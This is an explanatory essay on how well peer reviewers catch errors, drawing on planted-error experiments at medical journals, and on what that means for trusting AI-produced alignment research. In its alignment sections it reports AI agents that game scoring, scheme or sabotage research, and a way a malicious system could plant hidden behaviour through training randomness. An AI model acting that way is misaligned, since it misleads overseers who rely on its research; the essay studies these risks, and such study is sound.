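# How well peer review catches errors, and what that implies for checking AI-produced research

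## What peer review is and how its accuracy is measured

In peer review, other researchers who work on similar questions examine a research manuscript, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. More than 65,000 English-language journals use some version of it, according to *Meta-Research*, a survey of 322 editors of journals in ecology, economics, medicine, physics and psychology. Researchers and the public tend to trust work more when it has passed peer review. The process itself is less widely known, and it differs between journals and the large conferences where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work.

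### From submission to acceptance at a journal

An editor looks at the manuscript first and may reject it at once (a "desk rejection"). Otherwise the editor looks for volunteer reviewers with some knowledge of the subject. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* (Barnett, Allen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which two to four reviewers each send back comments and an advisory recommendation, and the editor then decides whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask for a revision. Reviewers mostly work alone. Only 2% of the editors surveyed in *Meta-Research* said that their journal encourages reviewers to talk to one another. At 57% of the journals, the reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors don't know who the reviewers are. At another 36%, neither side knows who the other is.

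Reviewers see a paper's text, tables and figures, but seldom the data or computer code behind them. About 12% of the editors reported that their journal requires authors to post their data in a trusted repository, and 7% reported the same for code. Even those rules concern what must be available after publication. Reviewers can ask for more, and of the 210 editors who gave a clear view, 95% would support a request for raw data, although about one in six of these wanted a compelling reason and few would make acceptance depend on the response. Such requests are fairly new. Bramley (2024) points out in *Ask, and it shall be given you* that when the journal *Anaesthesia* began requesting patient data and code for clinical trials under review, in June 2023, nobody had yet studied how often a journal could get them at that stage.

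A review takes several hours of work. Reviewers at the three journals that Barnett and colleagues surveyed reported a median of three hours. *Scientific sinkhole*, another survey, found about four hours for a first review and two for reviewing the revised paper, and the older surveys that *A billion-dollar donation* collects range from five to eight and a half hours. All of these figures are reviewers' own recollections, and people tend to overstate how long they work. The first round of review takes far longer than the work itself, about ten weeks in medicine and seventeen in the social sciences and humanities, according to SciRev's *Average duration first review round 15 weeks*.

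### From submission to acceptance at a machine-learning conference

In computer science, a conference paper is a finished publication, often with at least the prestige of a journal article. The conferences that matter most here are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each has a single submission deadline and announces all its decisions on the same day. At ICLR the two dates are three to four months apart, according to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), and the organisers assign reviewers using a computed match between paper and reviewer, the reviewers' bids for papers they would like to read, and suggestions from the area chairs. An area chair is a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, recruits reviewers for them, prompts those reviewers when needed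 and can overrule them.

Each paper gets about three reviews, sometimes up to five. The authors respond in writing, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, and the area chair and a more senior colleague then make a decision. The scores are not formally binding, but in practice their average "anchors attention", as *Rejoinder* (2026) puts it. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), however, says that the area chairs' reading of the reviews largely determines which papers are accepted.

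Reviewers are a mixed group. ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, some of them authors whom the conference required to review in return. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of 1,486 of the reviewers and chairs, of whom 37% were PhD students and 33% were faculty. Half of the reviewers who answered had used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in their reviewing, most often to polish their own prose or to understand the paper.

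The conferences publish instructions on how closely these reviewers are supposed to read. The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) limits the main text to nine pages. Authors can put proofs and experimental details in appendices and upload code and data in a separate file, but reviewers need not read the supplementary material. ICML likewise expects its reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the rest. NeurIPS reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The definitions of levels 1 to 3 all state that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, and level 3 is "fairly confident". A reviewer can therefore follow the rules, declare fair confidence and recommend acceptance without having gone through the derivation the paper depends on.

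Nobody seems to have timed conference reviewers, and the figures in circulation are assumptions. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, assume a proper review takes two hours, which comes to about 184,000 hours for the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 at three reviews each. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) assumes three hours, which comes to about 375,000 hours for the 125,048 reviews that submissions to ICLR 2027 had received by early November 2026. Although these totals are large, three reviewers would together spend only six to nine hours on a paper that may have taken its authors months.

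### The several jobs of review

Editors and conference chairs ask reviewers to find mistakes, judge whether a result is important, help the authors improve the text, and help decide which papers get a limited number of places. NeurIPS reviewers score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and a paper can score badly on the last three even if every statement in it is true. Reviewers have only a few hours for all of these tasks, and people disagree about which should come first. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, 203 researchers ranked the tasks involved in reviewing a clinical trial, and their top choices were not the tasks journal editors most often request.

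Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well reviewers find errors, which is what matters to anyone who wants to rely on a result. NeurIPS accepted only 24.5% of its submissions in 2025, but reviewers may reject a correct paper because it is dull or accept a wrong one because it is exciting. An overall assessment of peer review can also be more favorable than an assessment of how well it finds errors. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments on working review systems and rejected the view that peer review is highly ineffective, finding it more reliable at keeping out unacceptable submissions than at ranking the good ones.

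### Errors by what it takes to find them

A reader with the right training and enough patience can find some errors from the manuscript alone. For example, a report may attribute a recovery to a drug when the study had no untreated group for comparison, the numbers in a table may not add up, or a proof may divide by a quantity that can be zero.

Other errors are visible only in the data or the code. A program that scores a language model's answers may count blank ones as correct. A merge of two files may have dropped a third of the patients, or someone may have made up the measurements. In such cases the manuscript describes a sound analysis that nobody carried out, so rereading it does not reveal the error.

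Other errors come to light only when somebody repeats the study. For example, a treatment may have looked effective because the people who happened to receive it were going to improve anyway. The text, data and code can all be in order in such a case, so rechecking the original data usually won't expose the fluke, but collecting more data can.

Reviewers ordinarily work from the text of a paper. They do not rerun the analysis or repeat the experiment, as Boudreau stresses, but judge whether the methods, the argument and the fit with earlier knowledge make the result plausible. They can miss an error even when the evidence for it is in the text. In 2012 the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined the baseline figures in one researcher's clinical trials, which describe the patients before treatment, and showed that random assignment was very unlikely to have produced them. The investigation that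 followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. The trials had reported the figures Carlisle used, but detecting the problem took a statistical calculation over many trials. The errors visible in the text are therefore an upper limit on what readers could find, and what they do find has to be measured.

### Detection rate and false-positive rate

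Two numbers describe how well a reviewer or checking process finds errors. The *detection rate* is the share of known errors it reports. The *false-positive rate* is how often it reports an error that is not there.

In an invented example, a reviewer reads 100 papers, of which 20 contain one serious error each and 80 contain none. The reviewer reports the error in 8 of the 20 flawed papers, a detection rate of 40%, and wrongly reports a serious error in 8 of the 80 sound ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Judging accuracy takes both rates, because a reviewer who objected to every paper would have a perfect detection rate.

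If an editor rejects all 16 papers with a reported error, half of the rejected papers are sound. Of the 84 accepted papers, 12 are flawed. The *residual error rate*, the share of accepted papers that still contain a serious error, is therefore 14%, down from 20% before review. These results also depend on how many submissions are flawed. If only 5 of the 100 were flawed, the same reviewer would catch 2 of them and wrongly report errors in 9 or 10 sound papers.

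The detection rate of a single reviewer and that of the whole process are different quantities. A reviewer may report an error and the editor may accept the paper anyway. An area chair may also catch what the reviewers did not. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes papers with high scores that were rejected because area chairs found serious problems every reviewer had missed.

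False positives are harder to count than misses, because somebody has to establish that the complaint was unfounded. Even checking whether a reference exists, which is about the easiest check one can make on a manuscript, can require several people. ICLR (2026) ran software over its submissions to find references to papers that do not exist, and the software had a significant false-positive rate. For instance, it would flag a real paper whose foreign title the authors had translated into English. Area chairs went through the flagged references, the programme chairs then checked them all again by hand, and at least three people looked at each paper concerned.

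### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant known errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many they report. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Because the experimenters know which errors they planted, they can calculate a true detection rate for those errors, but this method cannot show how well reviewers catch mistakes that nobody thought to plant or that lie outside the text.

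Reviewer agreement is much easier to study, since every journal and conference already has several opinions on the same paper. It can show how far a verdict depends on who reviewed the paper, but not whether the verdict was right. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model, which they fitted to experiments at NeurIPS where two committees judged the same papers. In the model, a taste that all readers share counts as quality. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because Boudreau argues that specialists notice different things, so two reviewers may differ when each has found a real fault in the part of the paper they understand. Reviewers can also be unsure of their own verdicts. When Barnett and colleagues asked reviewers in a survey to spread percentages over the possible recommendations, only 23% put everything on the one they had given.

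Replicating published studies can reveal errors that no reader could have found in the manuscript. It can show how often peer-reviewed findings fail to replicate, but not whether reviewers could have detected the problems, and a failed replication may itself be flawed. It also leaves out the papers that reviewers rejected, so it cannot give a detection rate. None of the three methods is sufficient alone, but their weaknesses differ enough to make all three worth using.

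### Alignment research and the agents that now do part of it

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. Much of it resembles other machine-learning research, with experiments, code and papers, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do part of it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that improve a model's score on some measure of alignment, build test environments, and watch other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People still choose the direction and combine the results into an *overall safety assessment*, a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. The work is called *automated alignment research* when agents do a large share of it. Some tasks, such as writing the code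 for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, but others, such as deciding what a test on a small, safe model implies about a large one, do not. Bowkis and colleagues call a task without clear criteria hard to supervise if human judgement on it goes wrong in systematic ways. Developers can't release a dangerous system to see what happens, so the assessment has to rest on indirect evidence, such as tests on smaller, safe models. Agents can produce this evidence faster than people can read it, and developers who intend to use it must decide, before releasing the next system, how much checking a result needs before they can rely on it.

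## Three views on accepting AI-produced safety research after expert review

Nearly all the researchers who have written most about automated alignment research expect AI agents to do a growing share of it, but they disagree about when a developer may rely on the results. Some think expert review is too weak to justify acceptance, and weaker still when an AI did the work. Others think checking research is so much easier than doing it that human judgement and experiments are enough for the early stages. A third group proposes rebuilding review with AI reviewers, mechanical checks and ways of splitting a large judgement into parts that people can check. The groups overlap. Geoffrey Irving, for example, helped write both the most detailed warning about review and one of the best-known proposals for strengthening it.

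### Review is too weak, and weaker still on AI-produced work

The warning comes from a May 2026 paper by Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They imagine a developer that builds a series of AI agents. Each generation works with human researchers to gather evidence on whether the next one is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence looks good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. A mistaken assessment could therefore allow a misaligned system to help assess all the later ones.

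In such a programme, the agents may sabotage the research, or nobody may find a way to align the next generation, though the developer would then at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set aside these familiar failures and ask whether a developer whose agents are not scheming, and who seems to have a solution, could still be badly wrong about it.

Their argument starts from the premise that the programme's overall safety assessment must both show a low risk and be calibrated. For example, about one in a hundred systems given a 1% chance of scheming should turn out to be schemers.

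An assessment like that requires judgements that nobody can check against a known answer. One is how far results from tests on smaller, safe models apply to the system the developer wants to deploy. Another is how much evidence many such results provide together, since ten papers that share one mistaken assumption provide much less than ten independent ones.

The next premise is that people make systematic errors in judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light, despite having no good evidence for it. Asking more experts does not cancel out an error that most of them share. An agent that learns from human approval will pick up the same errors, because the people approving its work do not mark them as wrong.

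Science has progressed because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether because of an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this process works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and that alignment research cannot rely on it at all. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the error, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

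The argument so far applies equally to human and AI research. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers will find agents' errors harder to spot than human researchers' errors, mainly because training rewards work that looks right to people and because agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. They conclude that research could pass extensive human checks and strongly indicate that a new system is safe, but still be catastrophically wrong.

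This is already a problem, even though people still make the large judgements, because tasks that look mechanical contain many small ones. An agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to read an unclear transcript and what to report. People who use the report rely on those decisions, mostly without seeing them. Bowkis and colleagues picture a later stage in which agents also propose the research directions and assemble the safety assessments, and people act like a funding body reading the results of a grant.

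The argument shows how a failure could happen but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The evidence that human judgement fails on these tasks is mostly historical, and the aether is one error against many cases in which physicists were right. The conclusion also assumes that people will accept AI-produced results largely as stated. A developer that knows such work contains hidden errors could give each paper less weight. Its beliefs would then change little, and bad research would waste effort more than it created false confidence. But to choose the right weight, the developer would need to know how many errors remain after review, and a company that wants to release its next product has a reason to guess low.

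### Checking is easier than producing

The opposing case comes mostly from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that people do not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They need an AI system that can make more progress on it than they can, so that they can spend their time judging its work. This helps if evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike thinks it usually is, and he said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that this includes alignment research.

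Leike gives examples from many fields in which judging is easier than doing. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Football crowds can tell who is winning, although few spectators could play at that level, and a buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. Leike also gives a counterexample. Consumers cannot tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, because that takes laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor products. A reviewer without a paper's data or code is in a somewhat similar position.

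For research, Leike relies on the experiment in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike finds this remarkably high given that writing a paper for the conference takes perhaps a thousand hours or more, about a hundred times as long as the twelve hours needed for four three-hour reviews.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds because NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of its submissions. Two committees that each picked a quarter at random would still agree on about 62% of papers, mostly because both would reject them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. The experiment is evidence that reviewers can tell better papers from worse ones somewhat more often than chance. A developer that wants to rely on a safety result needs reviewers who rarely accept anything badly wrong, which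 is a much stronger requirement.

Leike has another argument, which does not depend on conference data. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked, and every AI developer would have to find one for itself. Anyone who expects people to solve alignment without AI is therefore already assuming that people can recognise a good solution.

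One of Leike's caveats is that work designed to mislead may be far harder to check than honest work. For instance, a malicious system could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know of the trick would find nothing wrong in the code. Checking may also lose much of its advantage when the reviewer can't run the code for fear of what it will do. He also accepts that researchers who optimise too hard for any measure of research quality can end up with work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed.

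A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that searching for strategies that look promising to reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them. This is a serious objection to training or selecting agents by human approval alone. It is weaker when training or selection depends on something other than approval, and Leike's more recent argument relies heavily on measurement.

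Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 working on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. Automated alignment research is such a task, he wrote, but researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of it, and agents can already work on those parts. Where agents lack judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, people could let them try many, keep the most interesting results and have the models replicate those many times. Leike also expects alignment researchers to be able to follow the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, since it is in their own field.

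An anonymous commenter on the post identifies a weakness in this plan. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas one model, or a few closely related ones, may make the same mistake everywhere. Repeating an experiment many times will expose a result that was due to luck, but not a bad assumption that every copy of the model shares.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) makes the case for delegating research to AI agents at scale. Nine copies of its model Claude did far better than two human researchers on a problem that Anthropic had chosen because a single number measures success. If agents can run experiments cheaply, volume might make up for weaker judgement about what to try, and evaluation would then become the bottleneck. Even on this narrow problem, some agents tried to game the scoring, and Anthropic concluded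 that people still had to inspect both the results and the methods. It also warned of an "alien science" whose ideas people could no longer verify.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) answered the Security Institute's argument directly in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had agents work on reducing known failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They wrote that Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks on which flawed human judgement lets errors pass, whereas in this study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed scoring method, but somebody still has to choose it and decide what a better score means. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study,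 acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is far harder than measuring particular failures.

Several people have proposed a division of labour on this basis. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for, which includes designing benchmarks, although in practice researchers do both kinds of work together. frmsaul (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, would give agents the tasks whose scores are easy to verify and have people choose the measures, build threat models and interpret surprising results (*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*).

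The more of a safety method the agents invent themselves, the less a benchmark can reduce the need for expert review. If people design the method and agents only fill in the details, people can examine the design. But if agents invent the method and people judge it by test results alone, people need to argue that those tests would have caught an unsafe system. That argument deserves as much scrutiny as the case for a method people had designed themselves. People could instead judge the agents' methods and reasoning directly, but that is expert review again. Otherwise, they have to trust the agents to know when they are right.

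### Carlsmith's qualified optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) tries to work out which kinds of research people can evaluate well enough. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, or ask who wrote it and how it was reviewed.

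Most real evaluation mixes the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi, partly because an ordinary person would struggle to make one up. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Peer reviewers reason similarly when they take a well-documented paper as a sign of careful work, but an agent can make a paper look careful with little effort.

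This exposes a gap in the argument that people must be able to recognise good alignment research if they can do it at all. Carlsmith points out that people have managed with human research partly because they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get things right. They may not have that reason with an AI system, and its output would then need a stricter check to be trusted as much.

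Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed and what the results mean. Those questions are less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and he considers the human record in this kind of work fairly strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements persist. Much alignment research is experimental and belongs with normal science. Researchers can inspect and alter an AI model far more freely than a brain, and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. But accounts of how AI could cause harm, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are largely conceptual.

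He would automate the experimental part first and use much of that automated work to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that this can produce an AI system as good at alignment research as the best people, without needing conceptual advances that people could make only with AI help. He is also somewhat reassured that companies have a commercial reason to work on the same problem, because they want to automate many other tasks that are hard to evaluate.

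Carlsmith has substantial doubts, however. Failing to evaluate research well is more dangerous here than in most fields. A mistake in research on making AI more capable may lead to a failed training run, but a flaw in a safety case may leave no chance to try again. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an agent should meet. In the essay's summary, he calls failure "unfortunately plausible" in any of three areas: evaluating the work, dealing with AI systems that scheme, and finding enough time and resources. He still thinks there is "a real shot" at success, and he doesn't think the alternatives, such as a long global pause, are any safer to count on.

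Carlsmith is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues, but he agrees with them that an overall safety assessment, which combines many experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk, is partly conceptual work. He differs mainly in thinking that people may be able to do enough of that work themselves to assess the first AI systems that are capable researchers.

### Rebuilding review

Few people defend ordinary peer review as it stands, and the most conventional of the many proposals for something stronger is to improve how people review. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication with Irving on its advisory board, pays its reviewers, gives them a bonus for early delivery and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper, which should improve effort and openness. Bowkis and colleagues support selecting and training judges better and having them deliberate in a structured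 way, but doubt that this will be enough, because careful people will still judge the hardest questions badly.

AI reviewers might help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. Leike was encouraged in 2022 by an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, on a task that was not hard for people to begin with. He proposed repeating this step. People would use AI help to judge harder work, their judgements would train better AI systems, and those systems would help people judge even harder work. This method, which he calls recursive reward modelling, depends at every stage on work remaining easier to evaluate than to produce.

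One view includes a strict rule to discard whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. Suppose an agent writes a program that relies on a certain number being prime but gives no evidence that it is. An AI reviewer can point out the gap, and the developer discards the program, even if the number is prime. The rule rejects many sound results so that fewer flawed ones get through. That may be acceptable when an agent can easily produce another candidate, but it rules out any sound result whose support people cannot follow.

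In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, so people do not have to trust whoever wrote it. Leike's example of a clearly useful and fairly safe AI researcher is a system that proves theorems and submits the proofs to such a checker. The checker confirms that the statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to decide whether the statement describes the safety property they care about.

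Other methods split up a judgement that is too large for one person. In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question until they reach a single point that a human judge can settle. The judge need not read everything, because each debater has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's case. Carlsmith lists debate among several ways of using AI to strengthen human evaluation, but he doubts that they work for tasks of every difficulty. For example, a large team of untrained online workers could probably not assess a new result in string theory, even if the task were finely divided and they heard many debates. He adds that evaluating work at the level of the best human experts is much easier than evaluating superhuman work.

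Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some parts will still require judgement, for example about how much we can learn about a normal model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one, and experts will disagree about them. Splitting helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, which nobody has established for alignment research. The second obstacle is recombining the parts. Debate was designed for arguments whose conclusion follows from their steps, but a safety assessment combines uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

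When people cannot check an AI system's output well, they can look for evidence about how the system behaves. Carlsmith suggests training the system on problems that people can grade easily, testing it on harder ones that they can still grade, and using the results to predict how it will do on problems they cannot grade. Leike warned in 2022 that a developer who relies mainly on such extrapolation is "flying blind", because the developer would not know when it stopped working. Bowkis and colleagues take the approach more seriously as a research direction, but they similarly worry that nobody can confirm the prediction without some way to grade the hardest tasks.

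An advantage of these proposals is that researchers can test them, partly by planting errors. Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who miss the flaws, and measuring whether AI help lets them do better. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in research while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing how much people have to read. An agent would distil a large body of research into a few new papers, and a separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone. Better predictions would mean the new papers had left out less, but a faithful summary of mistaken research would score just as well.

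### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is factual, and the most basic question is what share of serious errors an expert reviewer catches. Leike's argument depends on reviewers being able to evaluate well, in a few hours, work that took months to produce. If they miss most of the errors that experimenters insert into ordinary papers, there is little reason to expect them to do better on harder questions about alignment. A high detection rate would settle less, because Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody would think to insert.

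A developer could make up for one reviewer's low catch rate by adding more reviewers, but this helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Three reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 78% if their misses were independent. The second and third reviewers would add much less if certain errors are hard for everyone to catch, which Bowkis and colleagues expect because they think reviewers share the same biases.

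Another question is how much false work gets through review and how reliably later research corrects it. Carlsmith draws confidence from the record of the experimental sciences, while Bowkis and colleagues point to psychology. Alignment research has something in common with both, because experiments on models are quick to repeat but the most important conclusion is about a system that nobody has deployed yet.

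Even if reviewers are good at catching errors in human papers, they might not be as good with AI-produced ones. Carlsmith worries that reviewers know less about what an AI author was trying to do, and Bowkis and colleagues think training makes errors more likely in the places where people fail to look. If AI errors are no harder to see than human ones, the main remaining difficulty is the volume of work to review.

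Whether machines can take over that volume depends on how often they catch errors that the agents they check would miss. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the author could be fast and tireless but still miss the same mistakes. A proof checker does not have this weakness, but it can check only claims that somebody has stated formally.

Review would matter less if researchers could test alignment results directly. Chen and colleagues do this with benchmarks, and Leike wants to extend measurement to much more of the field. Bowkis and colleagues reply that every available test is a stand-in for how a more capable system will behave once deployed. Developers could tolerate fairly weak review if methods that pass tests on today's models keep working on their successors. If those methods often stop working, the decision to deploy still depends on someone's judgement of what the tests mean.

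## How many planted errors reviewers find

Nearly all the planted-error experiments on human reviewers took place at medical journals, starting in the 1990s. A typical reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

### The first experiments

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a treatment for migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom returned a review. On average, these reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

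Reviewers who found more errors tended to give harsher verdicts. Those who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for a revision reported 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper reported 17%.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) ran a similar experiment at the *BMJ*. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, altered it to contain eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The experiment was mainly meant to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

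### The *BMJ* training trial

The largest experiment, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), was designed to test whether training improves reviews. The team took three published papers about randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part, roughly half of those the team had considered. All of them received the first paper before any training, and those who stayed in the study received the second and third over the following months. Two researchers, who did not know who had received training, counted how many of the major errors each reviewer had found, and their counts agreed closely.

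In a later, fuller analysis of the errors, Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. The last two averages include reviewers who had received training, so they slightly overstate what an ordinary reviewer finds. The untrained group found an average of 2.13 errors (24%) in the second paper and 2.71 (30%) in the third.

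Reviewers varied widely around these averages. Nearly a quarter found one error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, an article that cites the trial. Another article, *Keep calm and carry on*, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected the chance of finding another, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been more skilled or more careful than others, so an editor who sends a paper to one reviewer may get a much better or much worse check than average.

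Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. This flaw is serious because a method of assigning patients that favours one group may make the groups differ before treatment starts, so comparing them means little. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, rather than errors in how the researchers carried it out.

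Even so, most reviewers reached the right verdict. Schroter and colleagues considered all three papers bad enough to reject, and 70% of the reviewers who went on to complete a later review recommended rejecting the first one. Reviewers can miss most of the errors in a very bad paper and still see that it is bad. A reviewer with a 29% chance of spotting each of nine major errors would find at least one about 95% of the time if the chances were independent, but would find the error in a paper with only one just 29% of the time. This helps explain how Boudreau can conclude that peer review is fairly good at keeping out unacceptable papers when reviewers overlook so many mistakes. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to rely on a mostly sound paper whose main result depends on a single bad step.

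### Subtle errors in papers that look good

Two experiments at orthopaedic journals come closer to that situation. In both, researchers planted five deliberately subtle errors in a manuscript that described a well-run study.

In the first, the surgeon Seth Leopold and colleagues made up a trial of antibiotics given to prevent infection after surgery. They wrote two versions with identical methods and the same errors. One reported that longer treatment worked better, and the other found no clear difference. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the team had warned reviewers at two journals that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, without telling them which one it was. Of 238 reviewers, 210 sent back a review.

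Reviewers of the version with no difference found an average of 0.85 of the five errors (17%), while reviewers of the positive version found 0.41 (8%). The second group also gave higher marks to the methods section, although it was identical in both versions, and 97% of them recommended publication, compared with 80% for the other version. Leopold's main concern was that journals would make new treatments look better than they are, but the results also suggest that reviewers check less carefully when they like the answer. If that is true in other fields, errors are most likely to be missed in papers that report success.

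The second experiment, by Kanu Okike and colleagues, tested how famous authors' names affect reviewers. Some of the 119 reviewers saw the names of well-known surgeons on the manuscript, and the others saw no names. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The two groups found equally few errors. Okike said in an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) that the average was less than one out of five.

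Okike also cautioned that the team had made the errors subtle so that the paper would still seem good, and that reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues. Reviewers may also notice a small error and decide not to mention it. The orthopaedic figures are therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers miss serious errors. They do suggest that detection rates can be lower than those at the *BMJ* and *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where the manuscripts were full of major faults.

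An older Scandinavian experiment indicates that the language of a paper can also affect how reviewers judge it. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about giving reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. Reviewers of the English version rated it more highly and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors Riis had planted. They may have associated English with better research, or they may have read less closely in a foreign language.

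### Training, mentoring and checklists

If reviewers miss errors because nobody has taught them what to look for, training should help. In the *BMJ* trial, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess a randomised trial. Another group received similar material on paper and CD-ROM to study at home, and a control group received no training.

On the next paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group, so training helped reviewers find about one more error each. On the third paper, about six months after training, the two trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors and the control group 2.71. After adjusting for how well the reviewers had done at the start and for the number of comparisons, Schroter and colleagues could no longer distinguish that difference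 from chance.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, draws a slightly more favourable conclusion from the same evidence. Its estimate for error detection comes from this one trial, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors and the others found 2.7. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concludes that training may help slightly, but it has little confidence in the result. Even if the effect is real and lasting, a trained reviewer would still miss nearly two thirds of the major errors.

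Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the control group. The paper deserved rejection, but the trial included no sound papers, so it cannot show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or just harsher.

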